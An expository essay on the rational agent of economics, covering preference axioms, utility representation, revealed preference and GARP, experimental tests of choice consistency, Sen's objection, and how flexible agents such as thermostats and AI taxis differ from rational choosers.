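# The rational agent of economics: what it requires, and how it differs from behaving and from responding flexibly

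## Four meanings of "agent" and the economist's definition

In economics, a rational agent is anything whose choices are consistent enough that an observer can describe them as maximising a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Economists developed the idea to model people who buy, sell and invest. But the definition refers only to choices, so it can apply to things that are not people, and researchers have tested whether rats, pigeons and insects choose consistently enough to meet it. More loosely, "agent" can mean anything that acts, or anything that adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings. Many agents in these looser senses fall far short of the economic definition.

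### Okasha's four concepts

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes four concepts of agent. The least demanding is the minimal agent, which is anything that does something. Okasha uses an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske to show how doing something differs from having something happen to you. A captive rat moves its paw towards a lever to get food. On another occasion, a scientist takes hold of the paw and moves it. The paw may travel the same path both times, but only the first movement is something the rat does. Dretske put the difference down to the movement's immediate cause, which is inside the rat in the first case and outside it in the second.

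Many things pass this test. Cells divide, hearts beat and insect colonies swarm from causes inside them, though outside conditions must also be right. Many machines pass too, but a species does not. It goes extinct when its members die and produces a daughter species when two lineages drift apart, but neither is something the species does, despite the active verbs. Okasha admits that there is more to say about what counts as "inside".

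A flexible agent senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. Okasha calls this an "intelligent agent", a term he takes from artificial intelligence textbooks, but even a thermostat meets the standard. The simplest flexible agents follow if-then rules based on what they currently sense. More elaborate ones learn from experience, pursue a goal, or search through possible plans. A plant that grows towards the light qualifies, as does the immune system, and neither needs to represent its goal internally.

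The intentional agent of philosophy is at the demanding end. Its own beliefs, desires and intentions must cause its behaviour in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" rules out accidents that a desire happens to cause. If a guest longs for a dinner party to end, and the longing makes his hands shake until he drops the soup, his desire caused the spill, but he did not spill the soup on purpose. Some researchers who study animal minds reserve intentional agency for humans, while others find it in many vertebrates.

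The economic definition of a rational agent is more demanding than the minimal definition of an agent and less demanding than the intentional one. Okasha describes the rational agent as, in effect, the intentional agent without the psychology, which leaves only a pattern of choice. A butterfly choosing a plant to lay its eggs on and a bird choosing a mate are both candidates, but no single choice can show whether they qualify. Any one choice fits some ranking of the options, so inconsistency can appear only across several choices.

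### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, introduce preferences through an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options, a person ticks one of three boxes to say that she prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent, meaning that she regards them as equally good. There is no box for "much better", so the answers show the order of her preferences but not their strength.

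Economists then impose two conditions. Completeness means that for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The full version also covers ties, so a chooser who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, must like A at least as much as C.

Neither condition restricts what anyone may want. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, gives the example of Peter, who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to one of carrots. This preference violates the theory only if Peter also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy.

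Sensible people break both conditions. A parent who ranks one holiday above another only when all her children agree has no ranking where they disagree. Violations of transitivity are also common. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with 36 questions about nine holiday packages. By April 2018 they had about 1,300 responses, of which only 15% were free of violations. The median respondent was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 sets of three packages. Some of the inconsistency came from how the packages were presented. A quarter of respondents gave inconsistent answers about three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. Almost everyone rated those two as equally good, but many compared them differently with the third. The conditions are therefore an idealisation of how people choose, and Hausman reports that few economists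 take them for universal truths.

Utility is a way of writing a ranking down. In symbols, u is a utility function for a chooser if u(x) is at least as large as u(y) exactly when the chooser finds x at least as good as y. When the options are finite in number, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee that such numbers exist. The proof is a recipe for producing them:

1. Find a worst option. Hold any option and compare it with each of the others in turn, switching whenever the newcomer is worse. Completeness gives every comparison an answer. Transitivity makes it unnecessary to go back, because an option worse than the one in hand is also worse than everything already passed over. After the last comparison, nothing ranks below the option in hand.
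2. Give the number 1 to that option and to any that tie with it, and cross them all off.
3. Do the same with what is left, handing out 2, then 3, and so on. Each round removes at least one option, so the process ends.

Suppose a diner prefers pie to soup, soup to salad, and pie to salad. If we number the dishes from least to most preferred, salad gets 1, soup gets 2 and pie gets 3.

The recipe always works. If two options have the same number, they left the list in the same round, when nothing on it ranked below either of them, so the diner is indifferent between them. If the numbers differ, she prefers the option with the higher number. For example, if soup has 2 and pie has 3, pie was still on the list when soup left. Nothing on the list ranked below soup then, so pie is at least as good as soup. If she were indifferent between them, pie would have tied for worst and left in the same round,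 so she must prefer pie.

Nothing is special about 1, 2 and 3. Replace them with −17, 0 and 1,000 and every comparison comes out as before. In general, let f be any increasing function, one that always turns a larger number into a larger number. Then f(u(x)) is larger than f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) is larger than u(y), so the new numbers represent the same ranking. It follows that nobody can read off from the 3 and the 1 that the diner likes pie three times as much as salad. Hausman compares utility to row numbers on lined paper. Jill writes the options she likes better on higher rows, puts ties on the same row, and then numbers the rows however she pleases, so long as the numbers rise up the page. Utility in this sense is not pleasure, and nobody pursues it. (Choice between gambles needs numbers whose gaps carry meaning, and the theory of expected utility supplies them.)

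Suppose the diner prefers pie to soup, soup to salad, and salad to pie. A utility function would need u(pie) > u(soup) > u(salad) > u(pie), which is impossible because u(pie) would have to be larger than itself. The recipe fails at its first step because every dish is better than some other dish, so there is no worst one to cross off.

A diner like this may have an orderly method. Suppose she compares dishes two at a time on price, taste and speed, and prefers the one that wins on at least two of the three. She ranks the dishes pie, soup, salad on price, soup, salad, pie on taste, and salad, pie, soup on speed. Pie then beats soup on price and speed, soup beats salad on price and taste, and salad beats pie on taste and speed. Her overall preferences form a cycle, even though her ranking on each criterion is transitive.

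With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a utility function exists. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a filmgoer choosing a seat in a cinema of 40 rows and 50 columns. She wants above all to sit far back, and within a row she prefers to be as near as possible to the exit on the left. If r is the row and c the column, the formula 50r − c + 1 gives her a utility function, running from 1 for the worst seat to 2,000 for the best. But if position can vary continuously in both directions, no utility function can represent her preferences. Each distance from the screen would need its own interval of numbers, from the utility of the rightmost position to that of the leftmost, and no two intervals could overlap. Since every interval contains a fraction, there would have to be at least as many fractions as distances. This is impossible, because an infinite list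 can include every fraction but not every distance. Economists exclude such cases with an extra condition called continuity, which any finite set of options meets automatically.

### Choosing "as if"

An observer usually sees choices and has to infer a ranking from them. A menu is the set of options open to a chooser on one occasion. A chooser counts as rational if there is a single ranking under which the option chosen from each menu is the best one on it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* uses the standard phrasing that the choices are made "as if" the chooser were trying to pick the best available option.

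The requirement rules out most patterns of choice among three options. There are three menus of two and one menu of three, which allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 patterns. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that only six of them fit a ranking, one for each way of ordering the three options.

However, the requirement applies only to the pattern of choices. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough. If nobody is good enough, she hires the last one she saw. She never looks for the best candidate. Suppose that Ames and Brook fall below her standard, while Cole and Dunn meet it, Dunn with a much higher score. From any shortlist of these four, she hires the same person as someone who ranks Cole first, then Dunn, then Brook, then Ames. She therefore maximises a utility function, but that function differs from her own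 estimate of quality, since she thinks Dunn is better than Cole.

Conversely, a voter who always supports the middle candidate, counting from left to right, has a clear purpose but is not rational by the economic definition. From five candidates he picks the third. If the two on the left drop out, he picks the fourth, although the third is still standing. No ranking of the candidates fits both choices, whereas the employer's choices do fit a ranking, so she counts as rational. Ross (2012) argues in *The Economic Agent* that economists do not in practice equate the agent of their models with a person. The employer illustrates the difference, because the agent who ranks Cole above Dunn exists only in the description of her hiring.

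Some economists go further and treat preference as nothing more than choice. Hausman objects that choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, so on a strict reading his choice reveals that he preferred death to eloping. He had no such preference; he did not know that she was alive. A defender can reply that economists are free to define preference, as a technical term, by choice alone. Hausman answers that they do not stick to this definition, because they still explain behaviour by what people want together with what they believe. His objection seems right about explanation. The "as if" definition still works as a test of consistency, but anyone who applies the test has to know which options the chooser was aware of.

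### Irrelevant alternatives and regularity

If a single ranking lies behind all of someone's choices, their preference between two options should not depend on which other options are on the menu. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For someone who takes exactly one option from every menu, it means that they must still choose the same option after any of the others are removed.

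Osborne and Rubinstein prove that, for a finite set of options, this rule is equivalent to having a ranking. A chooser with a ranking follows the rule, because the best option on a large menu is still the best after others are removed. Conversely, suppose a chooser follows the rule. They pick from all the options, set that pick aside, pick again from the rest, and continue until every option is on a list. For any menu, the option that comes earliest on the list was picked from a set that included every other option on the menu. By the rule, the chooser also picks it from the menu, so the list is the ranking.

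Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the best-known counterexample in 1957. A man in a strange city walks into a restaurant that offers salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00. He doubts the kitchen's skill, so he orders salmon. The waiter then tells him that the restaurant also serves fried snails and frog's legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak. No ranking of the four dishes fits both orders, because his choice between salmon and steak reversed when the menu grew. Yet he reasoned well, since a kitchen that serves snails and frog's legs can probably cook a steak.

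His choices are consistent if we count "steak from a good kitchen" and "steak from a doubtful kitchen" as different dishes. He then ranks the good steak first, the salmon next and the doubtful steak below it. But any choices can be made consistent this way. If "pie when the alternative is soup" and "pie when the alternative is salad" are different options, the diner whose preferences formed a circle is consistent too, and the definition excludes nothing. Hausman cites a rule from the philosopher John Broome that would prevent this by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. But applying the rule requires a view about which preferences are reasonable, which the formal definition was supposed to avoid. Any claim that a chooser is or isn't rational therefore depends on a prior decision about what the options are.

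Real people's choices also vary from one occasion to the next, and researchers often have only the share of choices that each option receives. A weaker condition for such data, called regularity, is that adding an option never raises another option's share. Huber, Payne and Puto (1981), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, state it formally: if x belongs to a menu A, and A is part of a larger menu B, the probability of choosing x from A is at least as high as from B.

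Suppose that tea and coffee each account for half the orders in a café, and that juice then arrives and takes a fifth. Under Luce's model of choice, which carries independence over to probabilities, the ratio of tea to coffee must stay the same, so each falls to 40%. Regularity would also allow 50% and 30%. It forbids only a rise above 50%. (For a chooser who never varies, every share is 0 or 100%, and regularity turns back into the rule about large and small menus.)

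People violate even this weaker condition. Osborne and Rubinstein asked about 1,300 people online to choose between camera A, with an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels, and camera B, rated 8.3 with 9 megapixels. 52% chose B. When camera C, rated 8.1 with 7 megapixels, was added to the options, 68% chose B and only 2% chose C. Camera C is worse than B on both counts but has more megapixels than A. If every respondent had a fixed ranking of the three cameras, adding C could not have raised B's share, because anyone who ranks B first of the three also ranks it above A. So if similar people answered both questions, at least 16% of them had no fixed ranking.

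Researchers call an option like camera C a decoy. Huber and colleagues gave 153 business students choices in six kinds of product and found the effect in all six. In one of their illustrations, a six-pack of beer at $1.80 with a quality score of 50 competes with one at $2.60 that scores 70. The decoy costs $1.80 and scores 40. It might help the cheaper beer by being clearly worse at the same price, or by widening the range of quality so that a gap of 20 points looks smaller. Shoppers might also take a cluster of similar products as a sign of what is popular. Huber and colleagues left the choice between these explanations to later work. The choice matters because a shopper who judges popularity from the products on offer is drawing an inference from the menu, much as the man in the restaurant did, while a shopper to whom the 20-point gap merely looks smaller has learned nothing about either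 beer.

### Three senses of "rational"

The man in the restaurant seems rational but fails the economist's test, which suggests that "rational" has more than one meaning. Alex Kacelnik, who studies animal behaviour, distinguishes three. Philosophers and psychologists call a belief or action rational when sound reasoning produced it, so someone who reasons well from bad evidence can be rational and mistaken. Economists call choices rational when they are consistent, however they came about. Biologists call behaviour rational when it maximises fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives.

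It is easy to meet one of these standards and fail another. The man who switches to steak reasons soundly, but his choices among the four dishes are inconsistent. A butterfly that lays its eggs on the plant where its caterpillars will thrive does well by the biologist's standard without reasoning. Osborne and Rubinstein note that someone who always chooses whatever causes her the greatest pain is rational in the economic sense. An animal that always took the least nourishing food on offer would starve, but its choices would be just as consistent, and its utility function would be the negative of the calorie count.

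Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik and two co-authors with showing that the economic axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour to be biologically adaptive. Okasha's 2018 book on agents and goals in evolution covers six phenomena in which adaptive and rational behaviour differ, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The starving animal shows why consistency is not sufficient. It may not be necessary either. A bird might eat seeds rather than berries when those are the only foods available, but switch to berries when insects are also present, because insects mean that winter is over and it no longer needs to put on fat. If its options are described only as seeds, berries and insects, the bird violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it may leave more offspring than a bird that never switches.

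## A shopper with a budget: testing whether choices maximise anything

A chooser counts as rational if one ranking fits her choices from every menu, but an observer sees only a few of those choices. Shopping is convenient to study because prices and the shopper's budget determine her menu on each trip, which is every bundle of goods she can afford. In revealed preference theory, economists test whether any utility function fits a record of prices and purchases. The theory starts from the idea that a shopper who buys one bundle when she could have afforded another shows that she finds the first at least as good.

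### A contradiction in two purchases

Suppose a shopper spends her whole budget of 8 on fruit each week. In the first week, apples cost 1 and oranges cost 2, and she buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. In the second week, apples cost 2 and oranges cost 1, and she buys 3 apples and 2 oranges. The budget and prices come from *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023), which then applies the test to worms.

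In the first week, 3 apples and 2 oranges would have cost only 7. She could have bought them and added a fourth apple with the change, but she took 2 apples and 3 oranges instead. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must rank 2 apples and 3 oranges above 3 apples and 2 oranges. In the second week, 2 apples and 3 oranges would have cost only 7, so the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking. No utility function that rises with quantity can fit both choices, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other.

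Economists developed this kind of test while trying to do without utility, which Jeremy Bentham had treated as a quantity of pleasure and pain. By the 1930s, as Blume and Easley (2007) recount in *Rationality*, economists generally accepted that only the order of a shopper's preferences affects what she buys. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and sought a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". He based it on a condition that a shopper's purchases either meet or break, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. The fruit shopper breaks this axiom, which requires that a shopper who buys one bundle when she could afford a different one never buy the second when she could afford the first.

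The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, which is not always enough. Take a shopper with 2 to spend and three kinds of fruit:

| Week | Apple | Orange | Pear | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | an apple |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | an orange |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | a pear |

In week 1 she could have had two oranges, so she prefers an apple to an orange. By the same reasoning she prefers an orange to a pear and a pear to an apple. Her preferences form a cycle, yet no two of her purchases conflict, because the third fruit is always too expensive. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended Samuelson's condition to chains of any length to rule out such cycles. Economists call the extended condition the strong axiom.

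Neither axiom allows for ties. A shopper who is indifferent between two bundles on the same budget might buy one today and the other tomorrow, breaking both axioms without being inconsistent. Sidney Afriat solved this problem in 1967 with a theorem about finite records of purchases. In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Hal Varian (1982) refined the theorem and named Afriat's condition the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). He also showed how to recover a shopper's preferences and forecast her purchases without assuming a particular formula for her utility.

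### GARP and Afriat's theorem

To state GARP exactly, let pₜ be the prices on occasion t, xₜ the bundle the shopper buys, and pₜ·y the cost of any bundle y at those prices. By buying xₜ, she reveals a preference for xₜ over y if pₜ·y ≤ pₜ·xₜ, so that she could have afforded y. The preference is strict if pₜ·y < pₜ·xₜ, so that she could have bought y and had money left over. GARP forbids any chain of purchases in which she reveals a preference for each bundle over the next and a strict preference for the last over the first.

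Any shopper who maximises a utility function that rises with quantity obeys GARP. A forbidden chain would mean that the first bundle had at least as much utility as the last, and the last more than the first. Afriat's surprising result was the converse. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem as the equivalence of four claims about a finite record of purchases:

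1. The record fits some complete and transitive preference under which every bundle has a slightly different bundle, as close to it as we like, that the shopper prefers.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. Each occasion t has a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of occasions s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).
4. The record fits the maximising of a utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave. (Concave means that a mixture of two bundles has at least the average of their utilities.)

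The third claim gives a way to construct a utility function from the shopper's purchases. We can think of uₜ as the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and of λₜ as the value of a little more money at that moment. A computer can quickly find such numbers or establish that there are none. If they exist, the utility of any bundle y is the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(y − xₜ) across all occasions. The inequalities guarantee that each purchased bundle xₜ gets exactly uₜ. Any other bundle she could have afforded on occasion t costs no more than xₜ, so its value for that occasion is at most uₜ, and its utility therefore cannot exceed that of the bundle she bought.

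Suppose the fruit shopper had bought 4 apples and 2 oranges in the first week, and 2 apples and 4 oranges in the second. Each bundle would have cost 10 in the other week, which was more than she had, so GARP holds. If we set both u's to 8 and both λ's to 1, the recipe scores a bundle of *a* apples and *b* oranges as the smaller of *a* + 2*b* and 2*a* + *b*. Both her purchases score 8. Her budget limited *a* + 2*b* to at most 8 in the first week and 2*a* + *b* to at most 8 in the second, so no bundle she could afford in either week scored higher than the one she bought. Some affordable bundles tie with her purchases, which is consistent with GARP.

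The fourth claim also limits what purchases can show. If any utility function of the broad kind in the first claim fits a record, a concave one does too, so no finite record of this sort can show that a shopper's utility is not concave.

The test can rule out some records of purchases only because economists assume that shoppers want more, so utility must rise with quantity. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without this requirement, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits any record, because every purchase is then tied for best. This is one version of the charge that any behaviour maximises something.

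### Near misses and easy passes

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one slip in fifty purchases is enough to fail it. Afriat therefore proposed a graded measure, an efficiency index that runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, we multiply every budget by a fraction e and count a bundle as turned down only if the shopper could have bought it with the reduced budget. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear.

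The fruit shopper's score is 7/8, or 0.875. At that fraction, each budget shrinks from 8 to 7, which is what the other bundle would have cost. Her choices then no longer reveal a strict preference either way, so she could value the two bundles equally. At any larger fraction, the contradiction remains. Economists interpret her score as meaning that she wasted up to an eighth of her budget through inconsistency. A trader who could deal at both weeks' prices could buy each bundle for 7 and sell it to her for 8, making 2 on her total spending of 16.

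*Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails, when a bundle the shopper turned down cost exactly as much as the one she bought. Suppose she spends 8 on 2 apples and 3 oranges in the first week, when 4 apples and 2 oranges would have cost the same. In the second week she spends 10 on 4 apples and 2 oranges, when 2 apples and 3 oranges would have cost 7. These choices violate GARP. But any cut to the first budget, however small, makes the 4 apples and 2 oranges unaffordable that week and removes the contradiction, so the index is 1. Such exact ties are very unlikely when budgets are drawn at random.

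A high score means little if almost any behaviour would earn it. When a household grows richer and prices hardly change, it can still afford everything it could before, so no purchases it makes can be inconsistent with its earlier ones. Economists measure the power of a test by calculating how often random choices would pass it.

The two weeks of fruit shopping make a weak test. Suppose a shopper spends all her money each week, can buy fractions of a fruit, and picks a point at random on each budget line. She breaks GARP only if each week's bundle would have cost less than 8 in the other week. That requires fewer than 8/3 apples out of a possible 8 in the first week, and fewer than 8/3 oranges out of a possible 8 in the second. Each has a probability of one third, so the chance of both is one ninth, and she passes eight times out of nine. Passing is therefore poor evidence that a shopper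 is maximising anything. Adding more budget lines that cross one another would give a random shopper more chances to fail.

### Children, students and a Dutch panel

Another difficulty with testing real shoppers is that their tastes change. Someone who buys soup in January and salad in July has not contradicted herself. Experimenters get round this by asking for all the choices in one sitting and then drawing one at random to carry out. Participants therefore have a reason to take every choice seriously, but they eat only one bundle.

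*GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) used this method with schoolchildren in Eugene, Oregon, and economics undergraduates. Each participant got a packet of 11 pages, each listing between three and seven bundles of potato chips and fruit juice on one budget line, and circled their favourite bundle on each page. Nobody had to do arithmetic. Participants had 30 seconds for each page, then went through the packet again and could change their minds. They took home the bundle they had circled on one page. The table gives the results. Its last row shows simulated choosers who picked at random, with each bundle's probability set by how often the participants had picked it overall.

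| Group | Number | No violations | Average number of choices (of 11) in violation | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders, about 7 | 31 | 26% | 4.3 | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders, about 11 | 42 | 62% | 2.1 | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates, about 21 | 55 | 65% | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| Random choice | 10,000 | 2% | 8.3 | 0.75 |

Even the 7-year-olds were far more consistent than chance, and the 11-year-olds were about as consistent as the students. Among the sixth graders, those with better marks in mathematics were slightly more consistent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

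Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26% of second graders can choose rationally, because more people would fail a harder test and fewer would fail an easier one. Two earlier experiments they describe support this. James Andreoni and John Miller gave 142 students eight budgets for sharing money with a stranger, and 9% broke GARP. Reinhard Sippel gave 42 students ten budgets for eight kinds of goods, and 24 of them, or 57%, broke it. *Ever since Ellsberg*, by Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), reanalysed a more demanding experiment, in which 154 people divided their money among three securities on 50 different budgets, and found that 134 of them, or 87%, broke GARP.

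A larger study, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), tested whether consistency matters outside the laboratory. The experiment ran online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. The computer then picked one account, with equal odds, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, participants received their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

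The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions. The young scored 5.1 percentage points higher than the old, people with high incomes 3.3 points higher than those with low incomes, the more educated 2.6 points higher than the less educated, and men 2.4 points higher than women. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version with 50 rounds.

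Choi and colleagues then compared each household's wealth with the score of the member who managed its finances. Their main analysis covered 517 households and adjusted for income, education, occupation and family structure. In it, households whose score was one standard deviation higher had 18% more wealth on average. Other versions gave figures from 15% to 19%. The link hardly changed when they also adjusted for past income, which suggests that it does not just reflect years of higher earnings. They conclude that the experiment measures a general ability to make good decisions, which people also use outside the experiment. But the evidence is a correlation in a fairly small sample, and people who score well may differ from others in ways that the study did not measure.

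Consistent choices can also be poor ones. Someone who puts every point in the first account, whatever the rate of exchange, gets a perfect score. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so on many rounds this person is buying points in the more expensive account for no benefit. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a hypothetical mirror image of each choice, with the two prices and the two amounts swapped. A person who cares only about money should be willing to make the mirrored choice at the mirrored prices. The average index for the combined record fell to 0.733. The fruit shopper's two purchases are mirror images in the same way, with more of the pricier fruit each time.

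Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of a general ability more directly in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*. They ran an experiment much like the Dutch one, with 22 rounds, on 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They also had two years of records of what each customer had spent on meat and vegetables, which they treated as 24 monthly choices. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the correlation between customers' scores in the two settings was close to zero. It remained so with three other measures of consistency and after adjustments for the power of each customer's budgets.

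The similar averages are misleading, because the supermarket scores contain much less information. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's choices among her own budgets 10,000 times and checked whether her real score beat at least 95% of the shuffled ones. In the experiment 77% of people passed, compared with only 23% in the supermarket. Seasons, discounts and the time of day all affected how consistent shoppers were. If most of the variation in supermarket scores is noise of this kind, they could not correlate strongly with anything. The result is evidence against using a single score to measure someone's general rationality, but it does not refute the link with wealth that Choi and colleagues found. In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided money between risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. Their scores on these three tasks did correlate,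 at 0.25 to 0.41.

### Is a preference a summary or a state of mind?

Some people who pass the test seem to follow simple rules. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo and colleagues describe one participant who put nearly everything into the cheapest security and scored 1.000. Another bought almost equal amounts of all three and scored 0.994. A third spent equal sums on each and also scored 1.000. Someone who thought the three securities equally likely to pay and maximised the average logarithm of the payoff would also spend equal sums on each. The purchases cannot show whether the participant had something like this in mind or simply divided the money by three.

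Some economists, of whom Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer are the best known, hold that it makes no difference. They write, in a passage Hausman quotes in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, that in standard economics "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous". On this view, a preference is a summary of what someone chooses. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that other kinds of evidence may inspire a theory, but they think economists should judge the theory only by what it implies about choices.

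Blume and Easley describe the advantages of this position. It assumes very little about what goes on in people's heads, and it makes it harder for researchers to introduce their own values unnoticed. It also doesn't rely on what people say about their motives. Psychologists have found that people often have no access to the mental states that guided their decisions, and someone answering a survey may have reasons not to tell the truth.

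Hausman takes the opposite view, that preferences are mental states which combine with beliefs to cause choices. Besides the case of Romeo, he points out that economists need to consider people's preferences between things those people can't choose between. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy must decide whether to propose to Elizabeth. To predict his decision, a game theorist has to know how much he would like her to accept, but accepting is her choice. Darcy therefore can't reveal this preference through his own choices in the way a shopper reveals a preference for apples by buying them.

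A defender can reply that preferences are about what people would choose if they could. On this view, Darcy prefers acceptance if he would choose it were it up to him. Hausman answers that this gives up the theory's main advantage, which was that it dealt only with what an observer can see, because nobody can observe a choice that never happens. Predicting such a choice also requires assumptions about beliefs. If King Charles had a blue button that kept the United States in NATO and a red one that took it out, we could not predict which he would press without knowing what he believed the buttons did.

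In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend the mental reading by comparing economics with other sciences. Nobody sees an electron directly, but physicists accept electrons because theories that include them explain the evidence well. Dietrich and List argue that economists should treat preferences the same way. Choices are evidence for a preference, not the preference itself, and other kinds of evidence may bear on it too.

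The two readings differ most clearly over prediction. Blume and Easley point out that an observer can infer nothing about the choice from a new menu just from consistent choices on other menus. Varian's forecasts depend on the further assumption that whatever produced the old choices will also produce the new ones. If the experimenters told the participant who spent equal sums on three securities that the first would now pay off half the time, someone maximising the average logarithm would spend half the money on it, while someone dividing by three would still spend a third. Until then, the two have the same revealed preferences. A summary of past choices is enough to decide whether they were consistent, which is all that GARP tests. Anyone who wants to explain those choices, or to predict what happens when circumstances change, needs a view about what lies behind them, which may be a rule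 of thumb rather than a preference.

### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen raised a different problem in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). He argued that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. Suppose a guest is offered a basket of fruit with one apple left in it. She would like the apple but takes nothing, because it is rude to take the last one. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. She appears to prefer nothing to an apple when there is one apple, and an apple to nothing when there are two, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Yet her choices are consistent once we know that she is being polite.

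GARP is open to the same objection, because it assumes an aim. Suppose the fruit shopper's budget of 8 is a voucher that she can spend only on fruit, and she wants exactly five pieces a week, of any kind. Both of her bundles contain five pieces, so she gets what she wants each time, and a utility function that peaks at five pieces fits her purchases perfectly. She still fails the test, because it assumes that she would rather have six.

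The usual reply is to describe the options more fully, as with the steak from a good or a doubtful kitchen, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two become different acts. This restores consistency, but those who reply this way concede much of Sen's point, since only someone who knows about the guest's manners would think of dividing the options there. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura instead built the social norm into the theory. They count a choice as rational if it is the best of those the norm allows, so the guest first rules out whatever would be rude and then chooses from the rest. Economists can test this condition as rigorously as the original one, but they must specify the norm first.

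More practically, experimenters can offer things that people almost certainly want, such as snacks for children or money for adults. This usually works, but not always. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their test on graduate students and faculty in economics, intending to use them as the standard of rationality for the children. In interviews afterwards, the economists said they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked. Most had chosen the bundle at the end of the budget line, knowing that this would keep them consistent. The rest broke GARP at least some of the time.

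## A thermostat and a swimming bacterium: flexible response without a ranking of options

Experimenters who test a shopper know her options, because they set her prices and her budget. It is less clear what options a thermostat or a bacterium has, or whether it has any. Both are flexible agents, but neither has to rank anything to respond to its surroundings.

### From reflexes to planning

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, define an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as hands or motors. They offer the definition as a tool for analysing systems and do not claim that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. Even a clock counts as a degenerate agent, though it senses nothing and so its hands move the same way whatever happens around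 it.

They then describe four designs, using an automated taxi as the example:

1. A simple reflex agent follows rules that link what it senses now to an action. If the brake lights of the car in front come on, the taxi brakes.
2. A reflex agent with internal state also keeps track of things it cannot sense at the moment. Before it changes lanes, the taxi has to take account of cars that it saw in the mirror a little earlier.
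3. A goal-based agent predicts the results of its possible actions and picks one that leads to its goal. At a junction, the taxi cannot tell from the traffic which way to turn. It needs a destination.
4. A utility-based agent gives each possible result a number. Many routes reach the destination, but some are quicker and others safer, and the numbers determine how much risk a saving of time is worth.

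Planning makes an agent more flexible. If it starts to rain, a goal-based taxi can revise its estimate of how well its brakes work and adjust all the relevant behaviour, whereas a programmer would have to rewrite many of a reflex taxi's rules. Russell and Norvig's example of rigidity in nature is the dung beetle, which lays its eggs in a nest and then fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away during the journey, the beetle continues to the nest and makes the same plugging movements without it.

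The utility-based taxi looks like the economist's rational agent, but economists define rationality by choices, however the chooser produces them. Suppose an engineer records what this taxi would do in every situation and stores the answers in a table, and a second taxi simply looks up each action. The two taxis make the same choices, so either both are rational in the economic sense or neither is, although the second one never compares any results. (Nobody could build such a table. Russell and Norvig estimate that one for chess alone would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries.)

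Russell and Norvig use "rational" in another way. They judge an agent by a performance measure set from outside, such as the amount of dirt a vacuum cleaner picks up. An agent is rational if it does whatever should score best on this measure, given what it has sensed and what its designer built in. A clock that keeps good time meets this standard, but the economist's standard doesn't apply to it because it makes no choices.

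### Purpose as the correction of error

An older account of goals came out of the Second World War. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of feedback.

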